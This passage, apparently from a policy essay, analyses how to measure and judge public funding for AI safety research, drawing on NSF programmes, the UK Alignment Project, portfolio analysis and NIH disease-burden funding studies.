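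The Alignment Project funds both kinds of project. One team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies rules and incentives for controlling AI systems. Another, at Stanford, will test a new way of training models at a scale large enough to show whether it works in practice. According to a directory listing for the UK AI Security Institute's fund, recipients also get cloud computing and credits for using AI models. If the recorded grants leave out this support, they understate the cost of the experimental projects most.

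Analysts who compare subfields should therefore report the number of projects, and if possible the number of researchers, alongside the amount of funding. A rise in spending on interpretability could mean that more people are studying it, or that the same people are studying larger models.

### Programmes that fund safety without naming it

A search for programmes with "safe" or "trustworthy" in the title finds only part of the funding. If the share that the Federation of American Scientists estimated still held in fiscal 2024, NSF's computing directorate spent about $41 million on trustworthy AI that year. That is about twice the $20 million a year that goes to NSF's dedicated programmes. Even if all $20 million came from that directorate, roughly half of its funding for trustworthy AI would have come through general programmes.

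The largest of these today is probably Future CoRe, the computing directorate's main call for basic research. Granted reports that NSF expects to spend $280 million on 400 to 600 awards under it. If 5 percent of that went to safety, safety research would receive $14 million, more than the yearly budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

Money from general programmes is weaker evidence of what an agency's leaders want, because the subjects depend mostly on what researchers propose and reviewers like. *NSFC Health Research Funding and Burden of Disease in China* reports that China's main funder of basic research spends about 93 percent of its budget on programmes with no preset subject. It also reports a modest correlation (0.40) between the funder's spending on each disease and the healthy life lost to it. Researchers' own choices can thus follow public needs to some extent even when the agency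 does not set the subject.

### Is a low public share neglect?

The Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety makes up 2 percent of AI research, which the news site Semafor said raised questions about public and private priorities. The same article put safety at 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent of Chinese ones. Paper counts don't show who paid for the research, so they can't establish that governments in particular are neglecting safety, though some other evidence supports that claim.

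US research strategies in 2016, 2019 and 2023 all made trustworthy AI an important goal, but the Federation of American Scientists found no clear rise in trustworthy AI's share of the awards it sampled. Companies have too little reason to fill the gap, because a company that pays for a safety discovery bears the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. The company can keep the discovery secret to capture more of the benefit, but then regulators and other companies can't use it. Hundreds of teams applied to the Alignment Project without success, so a shortage of willing researchers is a weak justification for a small budget.

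The opposing argument is that a public funder should consider what its money adds to other funding. Private sources supplied 73 percent of AI investment in the European Union in 2023, according to *What gets measured gets managed*, and AI companies have the largest models and computers. Suppose companies spend $90 million on interpretability and nothing on the theory of oversight, and a government has $10 million to divide between the two. If it divides the money equally, interpretability gets $95 million in total and oversight gets $5 million. If it spends everything on oversight, that subject gets twice as much, and interpretability still has $90 million. But someone who looked only at public grants would think the government was ignoring interpretability.

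This argument supports two different policies. A government can leave all safety research to companies and charities and spend its money elsewhere, or it can fund the safety research they won't pay for. The UK AISI Challenge Fund follows the second policy and asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Federation's own recommendations also fit this policy, since the Federation asks NSF to consider private investment and then spend more on the trustworthy AI research that companies have too little incentive to do.

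Much of the disagreement is about whether private research can replace public research. If companies publish their methods and outsiders can check them, a government has good reason to fund something else. But a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, so an independent study is useful even if it repeats the company's work. Charities can also change their plans quickly. A public funder that relied on them might find in a few years that nobody was training researchers in the subject.

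An analyst can test whether a low public share reflects a division of labour or neglect by comparing public, charitable and company work in each subfield. A low share fits a division of labour if others cover the subject well and their results are open. The evidence of neglect is much stronger if the subject gets little support from anyone. Documents in which the funder explained its choice at the time also help, because a funder that never considered the subject can still claim a division of labour afterwards.

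### Research portfolio analysis

A research portfolio is the set of projects a funder or group of funders supports. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, recommend comparing a funder's stated mission with the priorities its portfolio reveals. They point out that a portfolio generally results from many separate decisions and is rarely planned as a whole. A subfield may therefore receive a small share without anyone at the agency having chosen that.

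The method starts much like a safety count. As Rafols (2018) summarizes it, the analyst sorts projects into areas, either with existing categories or by grouping similar texts, and finds how a funder's work is spread across them. The analyst then tries to relate that spread to what society needs. Rafols warns that this step is difficult because needs are hard to extract from project texts and the link between a line of research and a policy goal is often unclear.

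The word "portfolio" comes from finance, where an investor can estimate each holding's risk and return in money. Wallace and Rafols think the comparison fails for public research because nobody knows how likely each line of research is to succeed, which they call uncertainty, and because people disagree about which results would be most valuable, which they call ambiguity. Research on viruses might lead to a vaccine, better diagnosis or an accidental release, and an analyst has no common unit for adding these up.

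Both problems are reasons to spread the money. If interpretability might fail, a funder can hedge by also supporting scalable oversight. If some people worry most about unreliable medical software and others about AI systems that escape human control, a mixed portfolio serves both groups. But an agency doesn't always need a balanced portfolio of its own. Wallace and Rafols note that when several institutions would all benefit from progress in a field, diversifying one of them may not improve the whole, which favours a division of labour.

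They also want analysts to compare whole portfolios, because projects affect one another. For example, better interpretability tools might make dangerous-capability evaluations more reliable, so cutting interpretability funding could make those evaluations less valuable. Ranking subfields one at a time would miss this. Vonortas and Ràfols (2019), in *The Use of Research Portfolios in Science Policy*, add that portfolios make a public programme's several goals easier to see. This helps people debate the goals, but it doesn't determine which portfolio is best.

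### The comparison with disease burden

Health research comes closest to having an outside standard for how much funding each subject deserves. Epidemiologists estimate the harm from a disease in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Several studies have compared these estimates with NIH's spending on each disease.

Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, took 29 conditions and fitted a line to the logarithms of both figures:

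log(expected funding) = a + b × log(DALYs)

In 2006, disease burden explained 33 percent of the variation in funding, down from 39 percent ten years earlier. Twice the burden was associated with 37 percent more funding. Depression received $335 million, $719 million less than its burden predicted, while AIDS received $2.9 billion, almost $2.5 billion more than predicted.

The line describes NIH's usual spending, so "underfunded" here means only that a disease got less than NIH typically gives for that burden. If NIH halved its spending on every disease, the line would drop by half, and the same diseases would appear underfunded. The result also depends on the model. Perinatal conditions got $297 million more than expected in the main version, but $194 million less than expected in a version that required a disease with no burden to get no money.

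Later studies differ more in their conclusions than in their data:

| Study | Diseases and year | Scale | Variation in funding linked to burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 in 2006 | Logarithms | 33% |
| Nimgaonkar and colleagues | 38 in 2017 | Logarithms | 31% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 46 in 2019 | Logarithms | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian | 26 in 2019, without HIV | Shares of the total | At most 5% |

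Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, interpreted their 31 percent as a sign that NIH allocates money in proportion to burden, although Gillum and colleagues had called a slightly stronger link modest. "In proportion" overstates the result, because strictly proportional funding would double whenever burden doubled. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found almost no link because they compared plain percentages, which give a few very large budgets far more influence than logarithms do.

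Earlier funding was the best predictor of later funding. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that spending in 2008 explained 88 percent of the variation in 2019. Disease burden no longer had a statistically significant effect once the analysis included 2008 spending. Laboratories, staff and expertise built up around a disease keep attracting money after its burden changes. An established AI subfield could keep its share of funding for the same reason, and an analyst might mistake this for a new decision to prioritize it.

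Politics can cause exceptions to the pattern. NIH's inflation-adjusted spending on dementia rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, largely because Congress demanded it. Carter and Gevorkian report that some researchers then added references to Alzheimer's disease to grants that had little to do with it.

AI safety has no equivalent of the DALY. Counts of AI incidents would favour frequent, visible failures and give no weight to a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Forecasts could include such a disaster, but if one expert gives it a 10 percent chance and another 0.1 percent, their estimates of the expected harm will differ a hundredfold even if they agree on how bad it would be. Research is also hard to assign to particular harms. A malaria grant mostly concerns malaria, while an interpretability grant might help prevent biased lending, chatbot errors and sabotage by an AI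 system.

Even an agreed measure of harm wouldn't settle how much each subject should get. The Institute of Medicine, which advised Congress on NIH's priorities in 1998, also wanted the agency to consider the quality of research, scientific opportunity, diversity of projects and the upkeep of laboratories. Gillum and colleagues add that heavy funding from other sources may justify less from NIH, and that the danger of AIDS spreading may have justified more funding than its burden at the time suggested. People who want more money for research on catastrophic AI risks make a similar argument about harm that hasn't yet occurred.

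### What each claim requires

The claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support. Most also require the evidence for the claims above them.

| Claim | Additional evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "This agency awarded more for AI safety under this definition." | Complete records for both years, one timing rule and a classifier with known errors |
| "Safety received a larger share of its AI awards." | All its AI awards, selected in the same way each year |
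| "Safety proposals were more likely to succeed than other AI proposals." | The number of proposals on each subject, including rejected ones |
| "The agency gave safety a higher priority." | Evidence of a decision, such as a new call or reserved money, and checks on proposal quality, costs and payment rules |
| "Its money increased the amount of safety research." | A comparison with what researchers would have done without the grants |
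| "This subfield gets little support from anyone." | Charitable and company spending, contracts and government laboratories |
| "This subfield is underfunded." | A judgement of what more research would achieve there, compared with other uses of the money |

Public award records can usually support the first two claims. The third needs data on rejected proposals, which an agency could publish by subject without naming any applicant. The fourth sometimes doesn't need those data, if there is other clear evidence of what the agency decided. For example, NSF's creation of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems clearly shows that it had decided to support safety, whatever the success rate was.

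The last claim always includes a view about which harms matter most, but a precise version also includes facts that other people can check. "Scalable oversight is underfunded" is too vague to check. Suppose instead that an agency rejected 30 oversight proposals that its reviewers had rated as highly as the robustness proposals it funded, and that no other funder supported them. Anyone who thinks oversight matters at least as much as robustness would then have a good reason to want some of the money moved to oversight.
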